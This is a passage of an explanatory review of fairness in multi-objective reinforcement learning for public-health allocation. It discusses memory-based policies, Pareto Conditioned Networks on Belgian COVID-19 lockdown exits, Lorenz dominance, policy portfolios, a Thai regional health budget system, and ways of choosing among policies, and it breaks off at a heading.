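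The theory gives less support than it might seem to. Siddique and colleagues prove that the best policy with a memory scores at least as high as the best one without. This must be true, because a policy can ignore its memory. They also state that there is always a set of fixed weights that selects a policy that is best under the generalised Gini function. Q is a counterexample if the service can't randomise, but if it can, the 7/17 lottery beats Q and the statement holds.

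That dependence on lotteries matters because Siddique and colleagues apply the welfare function to expected totals, as SER does. Their argument for randomness is the same as the one for the lottery between P and R, and it fails under ESR, where a lottery between two policies scores the average of their scores and so can never score higher than the better one. A planner who cares about each actual outcome has good reason to give the policy a memory, but needs randomness only to break ties.

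### What a memory costs

Keeping a running total for each group greatly increases the number of states. If each of five groups can gain 0 or 1 a week, each has 53 possible totals after a year, and together they have 53⁵, or about 418 million, combinations. The program would have to learn what to do for each combination in every medical state.

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, tested how serious this is. Their program repeatedly divided two items among ten recipients, two of whom nearly always benefited more than the rest. With a complete memory, it learned to share fairly in runs of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it did no better than a program with no memory. More training might have helped, since every program trained for a million steps in total, or only about 100 runs of 10,000 steps.

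Their remedy is to discount past gains. At each step, the program multiplies the old total by a factor below 1 before adding the new gain, which keeps the total within fixed limits. A factor of 0.99 worked well for both the product and the minimum, even in the longest runs. Discounting also reduces how strongly the program favors newcomers. If Alice has been receiving benefits alone for ten steps when Bob arrives, a program that counts all past gains in full may give Bob everything until he catches up, although Alice took nothing from him.

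In a health service, however, giving less weight to past neglect is an ethical choice. With a weekly factor of 0.99, neglect from five years ago keeps only 7 per cent of its weight. A group that the service ignored for years would lose most of its claim just because the service took so long to act. Kumar and Yeoh justify this fading partly with evidence that people forgive old wrongs, but that is a weak reason if the old neglect still affects patients' health.

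Alamdari and colleagues make learning more efficient without discarding the running totals. In their simulations, the totals don't affect how the world responds to an action. After each real step, their program can therefore calculate the result of the same step with different totals and train on those imaginary cases too. In a simulation with five customers and 100 doughnuts, this produced higher Nash welfare than the other memory methods they tried. The method would be less reliable in a clinic where past care changes how patients respond.

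Policies with a memory are also harder to explain. A clinic can post a simple rule such as "the sickest patient first". But if a decision depends on accrued rewards, nobody can explain it, or tell whether it was fair or a mistake, without the totals for that day and, if the policy randomises, a record of the draw.

The most serious objection, which the ventilator penalty also raised, is that equally ill patients can be treated differently because of what their groups have already received. With accrued rewards, luck alone can cause this. If several members of group A recover unexpectedly well in March, a patient in A may lose a scarce treatment in April to an equally ill patient in B. Her group's good outcomes hardly justify this to her, since she did not benefit from them.

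The planner could store the gains that the service expected from each treatment instead of the actual gains. Earlier patients' luck would then no longer put later patients at a disadvantage, but a group that had suffered bad luck would get no help in catching up. The choice between storing expected and actual gains raises the same dispute as the choice between SER and ESR.

The objection has much less force when the same people return each time. If a mother has gone two months without calls, using that record to move her up the list compensates the same person who missed out.

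## Learning a set of policies and leaving the trade-off open

Every method so far requires an ethical decision before training starts, such as choosing a set of weights, a floor or a value of p. A health authority may not be ready to make that decision, or may answer to a council that will make it later. The authority can instead train a program to find the whole Pareto front, or an approximation of it, and choose a policy after seeing the results.

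The front depends on what the policies can achieve, not on anyone's preferences. Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, point out that decision-makers who change their minds can therefore switch to another policy on the front without retraining. The front also shows how much one group loses when the other gains. Moving from P to Q takes six healthy years per 100 members from group A and gives four to B, so A loses 1.5 years for each year B gains. Moving from Q to R takes three from A and gives four to B, so A loses only 0.75 years for each year B gains, although by then B's gain is no longer smaller than A's.

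### How quickly the set grows

With more groups, one policy is less likely to be at least as good as another for every group. Suppose 1,000 policies each give every group a random gain, independent of the other groups' gains. On average, about 7 of the policies are undominated with two groups, 29 with three, 157 with five and 765 with ten. Real gains are not independent. The front is smaller than in this example if the same measures help everyone, and larger if groups compete for the same nurses or vaccines.

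The front can also grow with the number of decisions, even for two groups. Suppose a programme can help either A or B each week, and its help is worth 1 unit in the first week and doubles in value every week after that. Over ten weeks, it can divide the 1,023 units between the groups in 1,024 ways. None dominates another, because any gain for one group is a loss for the other. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026) use an example of this kind in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* to show that the front can double in size with each extra decision.

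### Asking for an outcome

Training a separate policy for every point on such a front would take far too long. A Pareto Conditioned Network (PCN) is a single neural network that can follow many policies, depending on the outcome the planner requests. Its inputs are the current state, the number of steps left, and the total that each objective should reach over those steps. It outputs a confidence score for each action, which indicates how likely the action is judged to lead to the requested totals.

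Training repeats five steps:

1. The program runs the simulation, at first with random actions, and stores what happened.
2. It turns each stored run into examples. Suppose a three-week run gives groups A and B rewards of (2, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), for a total of (3, 4). The first week's action becomes the right answer to "three weeks left, (3, 4) wanted". The second week's action answers "two weeks left, (1, 4) wanted", and the third week's answers "one week left, (1, 1) wanted".
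3. The network learns to predict the action from the state and the request, as an image classifier learns to predict a label.
4. The program picks an undominated result at random and asks for slightly more of one objective. The increase is random, up to the standard deviation of that objective across the undominated results. If the program had found P, Q and R and picked Q, it might ask for anything up to (9.7, 6) or (6, 9.3).
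5. It adds the new runs to the store and deletes the least useful ones, which are those far from the undominated results or crowded close to others.

Every stored run is a correct example of how to get its own result, even if that result was poor. The training targets therefore don't shift as the network improves. Shifting targets are a common source of instability in reinforcement learning. The method also doesn't put weights on the outcomes, so a planner who asks for (6, 6) can reach a policy like Q, which no weighted sum selects.

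After each step, the program reduces the request by the rewards received. The request therefore carries information about past rewards, much like the accrued rewards described earlier. If A does unexpectedly well in the first weeks, less of its target remains, and later decisions can favour B.

A planner should choose from the results that the program has already achieved. If the planner requests (12, 10), which no policy can deliver, the network will still choose actions, and its output will not show that the request was impossible.

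### Scoring a whole set

Researchers usually compare learned sets by their *hypervolume*. They choose a reference point that is worse than every result, draw a box from it to each value vector, and measure the area or volume that the boxes cover together. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the boxes of P, Q and R cover 60 square units. Removing any one of them leaves 48, so they are equally valuable by this measure. Adding S would not change the area covered.

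If the reference point were (−10, −10) instead, losing P would reduce the hypervolume by 72 units and losing R by 52, but losing Q would still reduce it by only 12. A distant reference point therefore gives an algorithm more credit for finding lopsided policies than for finding balanced ones.

A set of policies can also have a high hypervolume despite large gaps. Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé tested PCN on Deep-Sea Treasure, the submarine problem, in a version with ten undominated solutions. Another method, which trains a separate policy for each set of weights, found only the two solutions at the ends of the range. Its average hypervolume was 22,437, less than 2 per cent below PCN's 22,845, even though PCN could find all ten.

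The *ε-indicator* detects this failure by measuring the largest gap between any solution on the true front and the closest learned solution. A score of 0 would mean that nothing was missing. The rival scored 0.667 and PCN scored 0.039. But calculating the indicator requires the true front, which nobody knows for a real epidemic.

In a further test with two to nine objectives, the competing method became too slow to run with more than five, while PCN could handle all nine. But with up to four objectives, another method matched or beat PCN on the ε-indicator, probably because PCN missed a few points. A health authority should therefore treat a learned front as a list of good options, since better ones may exist between them.

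### Belgium's exit from lockdown

The Belgian COVID-19 study is a good starting point for health because it applies PCN to an epidemic model that had informed real policy. Reymond and colleagues simulated the period from 4 May 2020, when the first lockdown ended, to the end of August. The model follows ten age groups, from under 10 to 90 and over, through infection, hospital, intensive care, and recovery or death. Each week, the program sets the shares of normal work, school and leisure contacts that people may have, written p_w, p_s and p_l. Contacts between the age groups are then

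C = C_home + p_w(C_work + C_transport) + p_s C_school + p_l(C_leisure + C_other)

where each C is a table of how often people of one age meet people of another. Schools close for the summer in July and August whatever the program chooses.

The original PCN chooses from a list of actions, but the network for Belgium outputs the three shares directly. Training reduces the squared difference between its output and the shares in the stored run. The two rewards are minus the number of new hospital admissions and minus the number of lost social contacts, a stand-in for the burden on society.

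The 100 fixed policies used for comparison ranged from a complete ban on these contacts to no limits. PCN's set had a hypervolume of 0.679, compared with 0.600 for the fixed policies, and dominated almost all of them. The difference was largest in the middle of the front, where some learned policies prevented more than 20,000 hospital admissions for the same number of lost contacts. Without restrictions, the model predicts about 150,000 admissions.

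That is a large improvement over a weak baseline. As Reymond and colleagues explain in the version published in 2024, each fixed policy applies the same share to work, school and leisure for the whole period. It keeps its limits in August even if the virus has almost disappeared, while PCN can ease them. Comparing PCN with a simple rule that tightened restrictions whenever admissions passed a threshold would have been a harder test, and would have shown how much of the gain came from learning.

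The most useful finding for an authority may be the bend in the front, beyond which people lost many more contacts for a very small further fall in admissions. At the bend, each person lost about 1,000 contacts over the four months, and there were 3,811 admissions on average. These policies cut contacts by 72 per cent, typically by leaving one of the three settings open and closing the other two. An authority can see where the bend is without deciding how many contacts an admission is worth.

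The 2024 version also limits how often the rules may change, because people find frequent changes hard to follow. The limit ranged from two to five changes for each of the three shares, roughly as often as the real rules changed that summer. Hypervolume, measured on a new scale, rose from 158.4 with two changes to 163.1 with five, compared with 140.5 for the fixed policies. With no limit it fell to 159.5, even though all the policies allowed under a limit were still available. The program explores by varying its actions at random, so without a limit it rarely kept the rules constant. It therefore missed the policies at the ends of the front, and the set it found was not the true Pareto front.

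Chance makes the figures on the front slightly too good. PCN stores the results of single runs and keeps the best ones, some of which were lucky. In an extreme case, a policy might lead to either 2,000 or 8,000 admissions with equal probability. PCN would keep the run with 2,000, so the authority would see that figure instead of the expected 5,000. Chance matters much less in the Belgian model, because each weekly total covers millions of people. When Reymond and colleagues ran the chosen policies again, the average shortfall was equivalent to 1,441 more admissions or 12 more lost contacts than requested. They warn that PCN does not suit problems where chance plays a bigger part, such as the start of an outbreak. An authority can correct the figures by running each shortlisted policy many times and replacing the stored results with the new averages and their spread.

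### Which ages pay

Because both Belgian rewards add all ages together, the front doesn't show who falls ill or who loses contacts. Reymond and colleagues trained one set of policies on hospital admissions and another on infections, and judged both by admissions and lost contacts. With up to five changes allowed, the hypervolumes were 163.1 and 161.8, so the sets look almost the same on these two totals. But at a similar social burden, the policies trained on infections allowed about 16 per cent more school contact, 5 per cent more work contact and 4 per cent less leisure contact. They were less restrictive for people over 60 and more restrictive for people between 20 and 60.

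An authority that chooses between two measures of the same epidemic is therefore also choosing whose lives to restrict, even if it doesn't realize it. Neither front shows who is restricted, because a lost visit to a grandmother counts the same as a lost meeting at work.

The burden reward doesn't count the lost contacts of people who are currently infected, because those contacts would spread the disease. As printed, the formula also omits contacts between people who have never been infected and people who have recovered, though it counts contacts within each group. If half of each age group had recovered, the formula would assign a given restriction only half the burden. A policy that had allowed a large first wave could then impose later restrictions with a smaller penalty.

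Since the model tracks ages, an authority could report each age group's admissions and lost contacts for every policy on the front. This would take little work and be well worth doing. However, the program will already have discarded any policy with slightly worse totals and a much fairer split. To keep those policies, the planner has to split the objectives by age before training. Using all ten age groups would make 20 objectives, so two age bands, under 60 and over, are probably a better compromise. Even then, the program could shift the burden between ages only indirectly, because it can limit schools and workplaces but cannot set different rules for different ages.

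### Reopening before the simulation ends

Some of the policies trained on hospital admissions began lifting restrictions before the epidemic was over. Infections rose again, and admissions followed at the end of the summer. The simulation stops on 31 August, before most of these admissions would have occurred, so the policies appeared on the front with low admissions and few lost contacts.

In the model, admissions lag about two weeks behind infections, so a program that counts only admissions is barely penalized for infections in the final two weeks. If 20,000 people are infected on the last day and 3 per cent of them will need hospital care, the admissions total is 600 too low, even before counting anyone they go on to infect. The people harmed may also differ from those who benefited, since older people are more likely to need a hospital bed.

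PCN also learned policies that reached similar totals without reopening early. An authority looking only at the front could not have distinguished these from the policies that did reopen early. Reymond and colleagues noticed the difference because they plotted the policies' actions week by week, and they conclude that such systems need careful interpretation. A more reliable solution is to continue the simulation well into the autumn, or to add the expected later admissions to the final reward. Counting infections as well as admissions would help, because infections rise first, but it would not detect a policy that reopened in the last week.

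### A pandemic model without ages

Chen and Zilka apply PCN more broadly, using a simulator that covers whole countries and can represent other diseases. The program sets the strength of closures, vaccination and quarantine, each from 0 to 10, over 50 days to limit infections, deaths and economic cost.

The simulator divides people into those who are susceptible, protected, infected, quarantined or dead, but not by age. Vaccination and death rates are the same for everyone. This is a serious omission for COVID-19, because much of the benefit of a scarce vaccine comes from giving it to older people first, which this model cannot represent. An authority therefore cannot recover the age pattern behind each point on the front, as it could in the Belgian study.

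The economic cost needs just as much caution. With closures at strength c and quarantine at strength q, it is

c + 5q × (infected / susceptible)

Chen and Zilka chose the 5 so that the two measures cost about the same when a fifth of the population is infected, and they acknowledge that they did not calibrate the formula to real costs. The formula omits vaccination, which is therefore free, so a policy that vaccinates at full strength should dominate one that does nothing. Yet the strategy they report for putting the economy first uses no interventions, not even vaccination, so it cannot be on the true front of the problem as they define it.

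Their simulator reproduces national outbreaks much better than the two alternatives they tested, but its error in the total size of the infection curve was 29 per cent for the United Kingdom and 91 per cent for the United States. They recommend using it to compare strategies and not to predict case numbers, which is reasonable as long as the error doesn't favour one strategy over another.

In one experiment, they raised the average number of daily contacts from 10 to 20, to represent a densely populated area, and kept the economic cost the same. Peak infections were nearly 16 times as high and peak deaths were 15 times as high. When they instead controlled the disease in the dense area, the economic cost nearly tripled. A single front for a country with both kinds of area would average these outcomes, so people in crowded districts could bear most of the deaths or most of the closures without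 any of the three objectives showing it.

### Ignoring which group is which

Separate objectives for ages or districts bring back the problem of size. An authority can shrink the set if it is willing to commit itself to a principle, while leaving the exact trade-off open. Michailidis and colleagues propose *Lorenz dominance*, which economists use to compare distributions of income. It sorts a policy's outcomes from lowest to highest and replaces them with running totals:

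L(v) = (lowest, lowest + next lowest, …, total)

One policy Lorenz-dominates another if its running totals are at least as high at every position and higher at one or more.

Suppose one policy gives two groups (9, 3) and another gives them (4, 8). Neither policy dominates the other in the ordinary sense, because each group does better under a different one. Adding up the outcomes from the worse-off group upward gives running totals of (3, 12) and (4, 12). The second policy therefore Lorenz-dominates the first, since the total is the same and the worse-off group gets more, regardless of which group that is.

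This rests on the axioms of efficiency, impartiality and equity from the discussion of welfare functions. If one policy Lorenz-dominates another, every welfare function that satisfies all three axioms ranks it higher, whether the function penalizes inequality slightly or heavily. The filter therefore leaves open how much priority the worse off should get. In the ten-week example, where every policy distributes the same total of 1,023 units, it reduces the 1,024 policies to the two most equal, (511, 512) and (512, 511).

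The filter removes none of P, Q and R, because their running totals are (2, 14), (6, 12) and (3, 13), and none dominates another. A policy with a higher total than all the others always survives, however unequal it is. Michailidis and colleagues give the example of (8, 0), which stays in the set alongside (3, 4). An authority that adopts this filter because it sounds egalitarian may not expect it to keep P.

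Impartiality is the more controversial assumption because the groups may not start out equally healthy. If the first group can expect 60 healthy years and the second 70, there is a good case for (9, 3), because it gives more to the group with fewer healthy years. Applying the filter to healthy lifetimes instead of gains reverses the result. If the gains are measured in years per 100 members, (9, 3) leads to healthy lifetimes of 60.09 and 70.03 years and (4, 8) to 60.04 and 70.08, so (9, 3) Lorenz-dominates (4, 8).

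The same change removes Q in the main example. With healthy lifetimes of 70 years for A and 60 for B, R has both a higher minimum and a higher total than Q, so it Lorenz-dominates Q. An authority should therefore decide whether to compare gains or final health before it uses this filter, because it will not see the policies that the filter removes.

Michailidis and colleagues also offer a weaker version with an adjustable parameter λ between 0 and 1. It compares

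λ × (sorted outcomes) + (1 − λ) × (running totals)

At λ = 0, the filter is Lorenz dominance. At λ = 1, it only sorts each policy's outcomes before comparing them, so (4, 2) beats (1, 3) because 2 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 3. Raising λ can add policies to the set but never removes any. The filter ignores which group gets which outcome at every λ, so adjusting λ does not help an authority that thinks this matters.

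Their program, a Lorenz Conditioned Network, works like PCN but keeps the stored runs that are close to the Lorenz-undominated results. They tested it on planning a new transport line in Xi'an and another in Amsterdam. They divided each city's areas into two to ten groups by house price, and each group's reward was the share of its travel demand that the line served.

In Xi'an, PCN's set grew from fewer than ten policies with up to three groups to more than 60 with ten groups, while the Lorenz set stayed below ten throughout. With every number of groups, the Lorenz network also scored higher on total benefit multiplied by 1 minus the Gini index, as expected, since both the score and the filter favour equal outcomes. It also overtook PCN on hypervolume with more than four groups, which is more impressive because hypervolume does not reward equality. Every program had only 30,000 training steps,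 and PCN had to spread them over a much larger set, so longer training might narrow the gap. The Lorenz set is not guaranteed to be small, because in theory the number of Lorenz-undominated policies can also grow exponentially.

### A few policies for every p

Kim and colleagues object to Pareto fronts for more practical reasons. A front is usually large and takes a lot of computation to find, and decision-makers get no guidance from it on how to weigh one group against another. They propose a *portfolio* instead, a short list of policies that covers every p-mean from the average to the minimum. For every p up to 1, at least one policy on the list must score at least α times the best possible score for that p, where α is a chosen target such as 0.9.

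The algorithm starts near the minimum and works upwards. With N groups, it first finds the best policy for

p₀ = −ln N / ln(1/α)

which is about −6.6 for two groups and α = 0.9. That policy is guaranteed to be good enough for every lower p as well. The algorithm then looks for a higher p up to which the same policy still meets the target. It begins with the interval from p₀ to 1 and keeps halving it, comparing the policy's score with the best score at the midpoint. When it has found such a p, it trains the best policy for that value, adds it to the list and repeats the search, until the list covers everything up to p = 1.

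For P, Q and R, the algorithm starts with Q, which scores 6 at every p. The best score at p = 1 is P's 7. Q's score is 86 per cent of that, so a target of 90 per cent makes the algorithm add P. If the target were 85 per cent, Q alone would be enough.

Kim and colleagues prove that the size of the portfolio is at most proportional to

ln κ / ln(1/α)

where κ is the highest reward that any group can get in one step, divided by the lowest. Their proof allows up to 45 policies if κ is 10 and α is 0.9. In their experiments, no portfolio had more than ten. Remarkably, the bound doesn't depend on the number of groups, because p remains a single number however many groups there are. It does require every reward to be above zero. If a group can receive nothing in some week, κ is infinite and the proof sets no limit.

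One of the experiments used data on 2,100 mothers in ARMMAN's programme over 12 simulated weeks. The algorithm chose from 200 existing policies, each trained with a different reward function, and the functions prioritised different social groups. When it chose a single policy, that policy reached at least 0.924 of the best score at every p. Two policies reached 0.982, and seven reached 1.000 after rounding. Policies picked at random did worse, averaging 0.479 for one policy and 0.545 for two. Most of the 200 policies therefore did poorly by at least one standard of fairness, although a few did well by all of them.

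This is encouraging for a planner who cannot decide on a value of p, because the disagreement between the average and the minimum lowered the score by at most 7.6 per cent. However, the "best score" is only the best among these 200 policies. If all 200 neglected the same group of mothers, the portfolio could reach 1.000 and still neglect that group. The scores also measure listening, which is only loosely connected to health.

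The guarantee also depends on finding the best policy for each p, which is easy when choosing from a list of 200 but not when a program has to learn each policy. In Kim and colleagues' simulated taxi service, a portfolio of eight policies with a target of 0.9 reached only 0.87, while a portfolio of three reached 0.97. Computing time can also be a problem. Finding the seven policies for ARMMAN took 69 searches for a best policy, and finding the ten for the taxi service took 144. A quicker version, which always searches next where the coverage seems worst, used seven searches for ARMMAN and reached 0.990.

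A portfolio relies on stronger ethical assumptions than Lorenz dominance. It treats the groups as interchangeable and also assumes that the p-mean is the right way to weigh them. These assumptions exclude the generalised Gini function and any extra weight for a group that has suffered past injustice. A portfolio also treats a small percentage loss in the score as acceptable, whichever group bears it. A policy that covers values of p near 1 only needs a high average across the groups. If ten groups could each have 10, a policy that gave nine of them 10 and the last one 2.4 would reach 92.4 per cent of the best average. Another policy in the portfolio would protect the tenth group, but the authority might not choose it.

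In the main example, the portfolio of Q and P omits R. Under the assumptions, Q or P still reaches more than 99.7 per cent of the best score at every p. But R gives the most to B, and a planner concerned about B's shorter lives would choose it.

Applying the p-means to healthy lifetimes doesn't solve this by itself. The four policies change lifetimes of 60 or 70 years by at most about a tenth of a year, so even S would reach more than 99 per cent of the best score at every p, and any single policy would count as a complete portfolio. The planner can instead compare how much each policy raises the score above its level under current care. R alone reaches at least 93 per cent of the best possible improvement at every p on that measure. The proven bound no longer applies, but the planner can check each policy directly when the list is short.

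## Choosing one policy from the set

Someone still has to choose one policy from the set. Officials can compare the policies and pick one, or researchers can ask the public how to weigh the outcomes. The people affected can vote or bargain. A program can also use managers' corrections to earlier decisions to infer what they want.

| Way of choosing | Whose views count | What happens when people disagree |
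|---|---|---|
| Officials compare the options | The officials | Whoever has the authority decides |
| The public supplies weights | People who answer the survey | Researchers take an average or a median |
| Groups vote or bargain | Everyone with a vote or a seat | The voting rule or the strength of each side decides |
| A program learns from corrections | The managers who give them | The method has no rule for this |

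### A regional health budget in Thailand

*Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Songserm, Pitakaso and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to give officials such a set. The system covers Health Region 10, five north-eastern provinces of Thailand with 4.6 million people. Every quarter it divides a budget among nutrition, mental health, risky behaviour such as drinking and smoking, and accident prevention. Problems in these four areas cause about 54 per cent of the region's DALYs.

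One neural network sets the budget for each area. Four others, one per area, choose the programmes and the people to target, and they exchange messages so that spending on nutrition, for example, can respond to high rates of depression. A further step adjusts the plans to fit the total budget and a limit on inequality. A simulator then estimates the effects over five years on 460,000 synthetic people, who change their habits partly by copying people they know. (Songserm and colleagues call this a 1 per cent sample of the region, but it is 10 per cent.)

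The three rewards are DALYs averted, DALYs averted per baht, and the negative of the Gini index of health gains across five income groups. The Gini index measures how unequal the gains are, but not whether the rich or the poor gain more. Training produced 127 policies, none of which dominated another. The table compares three of them with past policy and with a plan drawn up by 15 public health specialists.

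| Policy | DALYs averted | Cost (billion baht) | DALYs averted per million baht | Gini index of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past policy | 631,842 | 18.3 | 34.5 | 0.243 |
| Specialists' plan | 732,158 | 19.2 | 38.2 | 0.209 |
| Recommended | 847,293 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 0.187 |
| Cost-optimal | 872,000 | 17.1 | 52.7 | not given |
| Most DALYs averted | 912,000 | 23.4 | 39.0 | not given |

The recommended policy is better than past policy on all three objectives. But the cost-optimal policy averts about 25,000 more DALYs than the recommended one and costs 1.6 billion baht less, so only equity could justify the recommendation. Equity may be a good reason, but Songserm and colleagues don't give the Gini index of the cost-optimal policy, so readers can't tell how much equality the region would gain by choosing the recommended policy instead.

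Officials can learn more from the differences between policies than from the averages. The policy that averts the most DALYs costs 6.3 billion baht more than the cost-optimal policy and averts another 40,000 DALYs, or about 158,000 baht for each additional DALY averted. The cost-optimal policy costs about 20,000 baht per DALY averted on average, so each baht of the extra spending averts roughly one-eighth as many DALYs.

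The most equal policy provides services to everyone and has a Gini index of 0.132, but it averts 16.3 per cent fewer DALYs than a policy aimed at people at high risk, which has a Gini index of 0.247. The targeted policy might be less equal because it helps the poor most, so an official would need to see the gains of each income group before choosing between the two.

Songserm and colleagues describe their recommendation as a compromise. They weight the three objectives equally and call this unbiased, but equal weights are also a value judgement, and two of the three objectives reward averting DALYs. They acknowledge that their method offers no principled way to choose from the set, and they worry that officials may simply take the policy that averts the most DALYs. They also list considerations that the model omits, including disease severity, political feasibility and priority between age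 groups. The last omission is serious because much of the benefit of better nutrition goes to young children, while road accidents mainly harm young adults.

Training appears not to have found the best policies. When the program was trained on health alone, it averted 821,457 DALYs, fewer than the 847,293 averted under the recommended policy, even though its reported cost-effectiveness implies that it spent more (about 19.9 billion baht). A program trained on one goal should do at least as well on that goal as a program trained to balance three. The set of 127 policies is therefore probably not the true Pareto front, and the real trade-off for equality could be larger or smaller than 16.3 per cent.

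Another version, trained without safety limits, did better than the recommended policy on all three objectives, averting 867,142 DALYs in total and 46.4 per million baht, with a Gini index of 0.173. In the full system, the limits removed 47 of 2,000 candidate policies. Some put more than 70 per cent of the budget into one area, and others relied on coercion or impossible deadlines. These are good reasons to reject a policy, but applying the limits meant that a committee of 15 experts helped to decide which options other officials would see. The study is unclear about how often the committee rejected a policy. One table attributes 17 of the rejections to the experts, while another lists 27 in categories described as detected mainly by the experts.

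### What the pilot can show

Throughout 2023, Yasothon, a province of 547,000 people, used the system's quarterly plans, which local officials adapted. Neighbouring Roi Et, with 1.3 million people, carried on as before. A combined score for nutrition, mental health, behaviour and accidents rose by 23.1 points in Yasothon and 2.4 points in Roi Et, a difference of 20.7 points. Songserm and colleagues present the 23.1-point rise, rather than the difference, as the main result.

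The pilot compared only one province with one other, so it cannot separate the effect of the system from other differences between them. For example, Yasothon had increased its penalties and checkpoints for alcohol between 2020 and 2022, which could have continued to reduce drinking and accidents during the pilot. The confidence interval of 18.7 to 25.5 points does not account for such differences. Songserm and colleagues also describe the two provinces as having the same regional governance, although Roi Et is not one of the five provinces they list in the region.

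The score includes screening rates and use of mental health services, so a programme that pays for more screening will raise part of the score whether or not anyone's health improves. The extra attention from officials may also have helped. Songserm and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns districts to the system or to existing policy. A third set of districts, where experts plan with the same data and budget but without the system, would make the trial even more informative.

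Health improved by 21.3 per cent in the poorest fifth of the population and by 24.7 per cent in the richest. These gains would widen an existing gap, although Songserm and colleagues call them balanced. If the poorest fifth started with a score of 50 and the richest with 60, they would end with about 61 and 75. The gains are also hard to reconcile with the pilot's Gini index of 0.203. If the three middle groups' gains fell between these two, the index would be below 0.04.

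The reported acceptance rate of 91 per cent comes from interviews with 34 medical directors, programme managers and district coordinators. Their support is useful evidence that staff can work with the system, but not that the people of Yasothon would have chosen the same policy.

### Asking the public for weights

*Public participation in crisis policymaking* (Mouter, Hernandez and Itten, 2021) reports on an online exercise in which 30,000 Dutch people advised their government on relaxing its COVID-19 lockdown. Participants saw eight possible relaxations and the expected effects of each, including the pressure on health care, and recommended which to adopt. A statistical model then estimated the weights that best explained their choices. On average, participants valued preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 as much as preventing 168 among older people.

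A planner could apply this weight to a Pareto front. Suppose one policy leads to 300 deaths under age 70 and 1,000 over 70, and another to 400 and 850. The second has 50 fewer deaths in total. But if each death over 70 counts as 100/168 of a younger one, the weighted total is 895 for the first policy and 906 for the second, so the first is slightly better. Someone who agrees with Harris that age should not affect the value of a life would reject this result, however many people had taken part. Public support is evidence of what people want, but it can't settle whether the weight is fair.

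The participants also objected to relaxing the rules only for particular groups, because they wanted the country to stay united. Weights on deaths and hospital admissions would not reflect this concern, so a planner who asks the public only for weights may choose a policy that most people would reject if they saw it.

An average can also hide deep disagreement. In the American survey by Shimamoto and colleagues, only 35 of the 440 people with usable answers gave the median weight of six to seven. Most of the others either favoured the rich or would accept less health for the poor to narrow the gap, and only 1.4 per cent simply wanted the most total health.

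Of P, Q and R, that median weight selects R. If A is the better-off group, a majority vote would also select R, although the third or so of the public who favour the rich or want the highest total would prefer P.

Some programs learn weights by asking people to compare pairs of outcomes. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that such a method can find every policy on the convex part of the Pareto front, but not Q, because no weights select it. The proof also assumes that people always report their true preferences, which is a strong assumption given how many of the American respondents gave inconsistent answers.

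A planner can avoid weights by showing people the policies themselves. Mouter and colleagues describe *mini-publics*, groups of usually 15 to 100 randomly selected citizens who discuss an issue with an independent facilitator and give joint advice. Members could recommend Q, hear from the people who would lose under it, and change their minds. They could also ask why nobody had offered them another option. Their main weakness is their small size. A random sample of 50 people has about a 36 per cent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population, so organisers may need to reserve places for small groups that the decision affects.

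### Voting and bargaining over policies

Suppose the members of A and B each vote for the policy that gives their own group the most. The groups are the same size, so P and R tie. If one group were larger, it would get its favourite policy, however much the other group lost.

The *Borda count* also counts lower preferences. With three policies, each voter gives 2 points to her favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. P, Q and R then tie, because Q is everyone's second choice. If S is added and the points run from 3 to 0, Q wins. Each pair of voters, one from A and one from B, gives Q 4 points, P and R 3 each, and S 2. Adding S therefore breaks the tie, even though nobody has a reason to adopt it.

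In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) avoid this dependence on a shortlist by treating every possible policy as a candidate. They describe a policy by its occupancies, or how often it takes each action in each state. The occupancies of all possible policies form a many-sided geometric shape. A person's rank for a policy is the share of the shape's volume taken up by policies she likes less. They estimate these shares from 500,000 random policies.

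Ranks also avoid the scale problem that affects sums, because doubling all of one person's rewards doesn't change her ranks. Alamdari and colleagues consider this important because a program that learns someone's rewards from her decisions cannot determine the scale of those rewards.

Two of their rules are designed to protect minorities. *Quantile fairness* selects the policy whose lowest rank from any person is as high as possible. They prove that there is always a policy that everyone ranks above at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of all possible policies. The *proportional veto core* gives each coalition a veto in proportion to its size. A coalition of 60 per cent of people can block a policy if its members all prefer the same alternatives to it and those alternatives make up more than 40 per cent of all policies. A coalition of 10 per cent needs more than 90 per cent, so it can block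 only policies that are among the worst for its members.

Alamdari and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, each of five people cared about a different warehouse. The Gini index of the five people's results was 0.439 when the program maximised the sum of their rewards and 0.286 when it gave priority to the worst off. It was 0.023 under the Borda count and 0.019 under quantile fairness.

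Part of this advantage comes from the design of the test. The simulation multiplied each person's rewards by a random number, and the researchers removed these differences in scale before measuring equality. This put the first two rules at a disadvantage because they treated the random numbers as real differences in what people had at stake. In health care, such differences are often real. A patient who could lose 20 years of life has more at stake than one who could lose a week, but both might rank the policies in the same order. Voting is therefore better suited to disagreements that have no common unit, such as how to weigh a closed school against a cancelled family visit.

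The ranks also depend on how the planner describes the actions. If a health worker can either call or not call, a policy that calls half the time ranks above 50 per cent of all policies for a mother who wants as many calls as possible. If the planner lists morning and afternoon calls as separate actions, the same policy ranks above only 25 per cent, because more of the possible policies now involve frequent calls. Voters may also gain by misreporting their preferences, and Alamdari and colleagues expect that no reasonable rule can prevent this.

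Representatives of the groups could bargain over the policy instead. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes bargaining as a multi-objective problem with a fallback, which is what each side gets if they don't agree. In Nash's solution, they choose the policy that gives the highest product of the sides' gains above the fallback.

| Healthy years per 100 members of A and B without an agreement | Result |
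|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Q |
| 5 and 0 | P |
| 0 and 5 | R |

When two groups bargain over a policy, the group that can manage better without an agreement gets its favourite. This will often be the richer group, because its members can pay for private treatment. If the groups take turns making offers, the more patient group also has an advantage, which puts people who are ill and can't wait in a weaker position. A planner can remove these advantages by deciding that both groups get an equally good outcome if they fail to agree, but then the planner has made the main ethical decision and the bargaining adds little.

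### Learning from a manager's corrections

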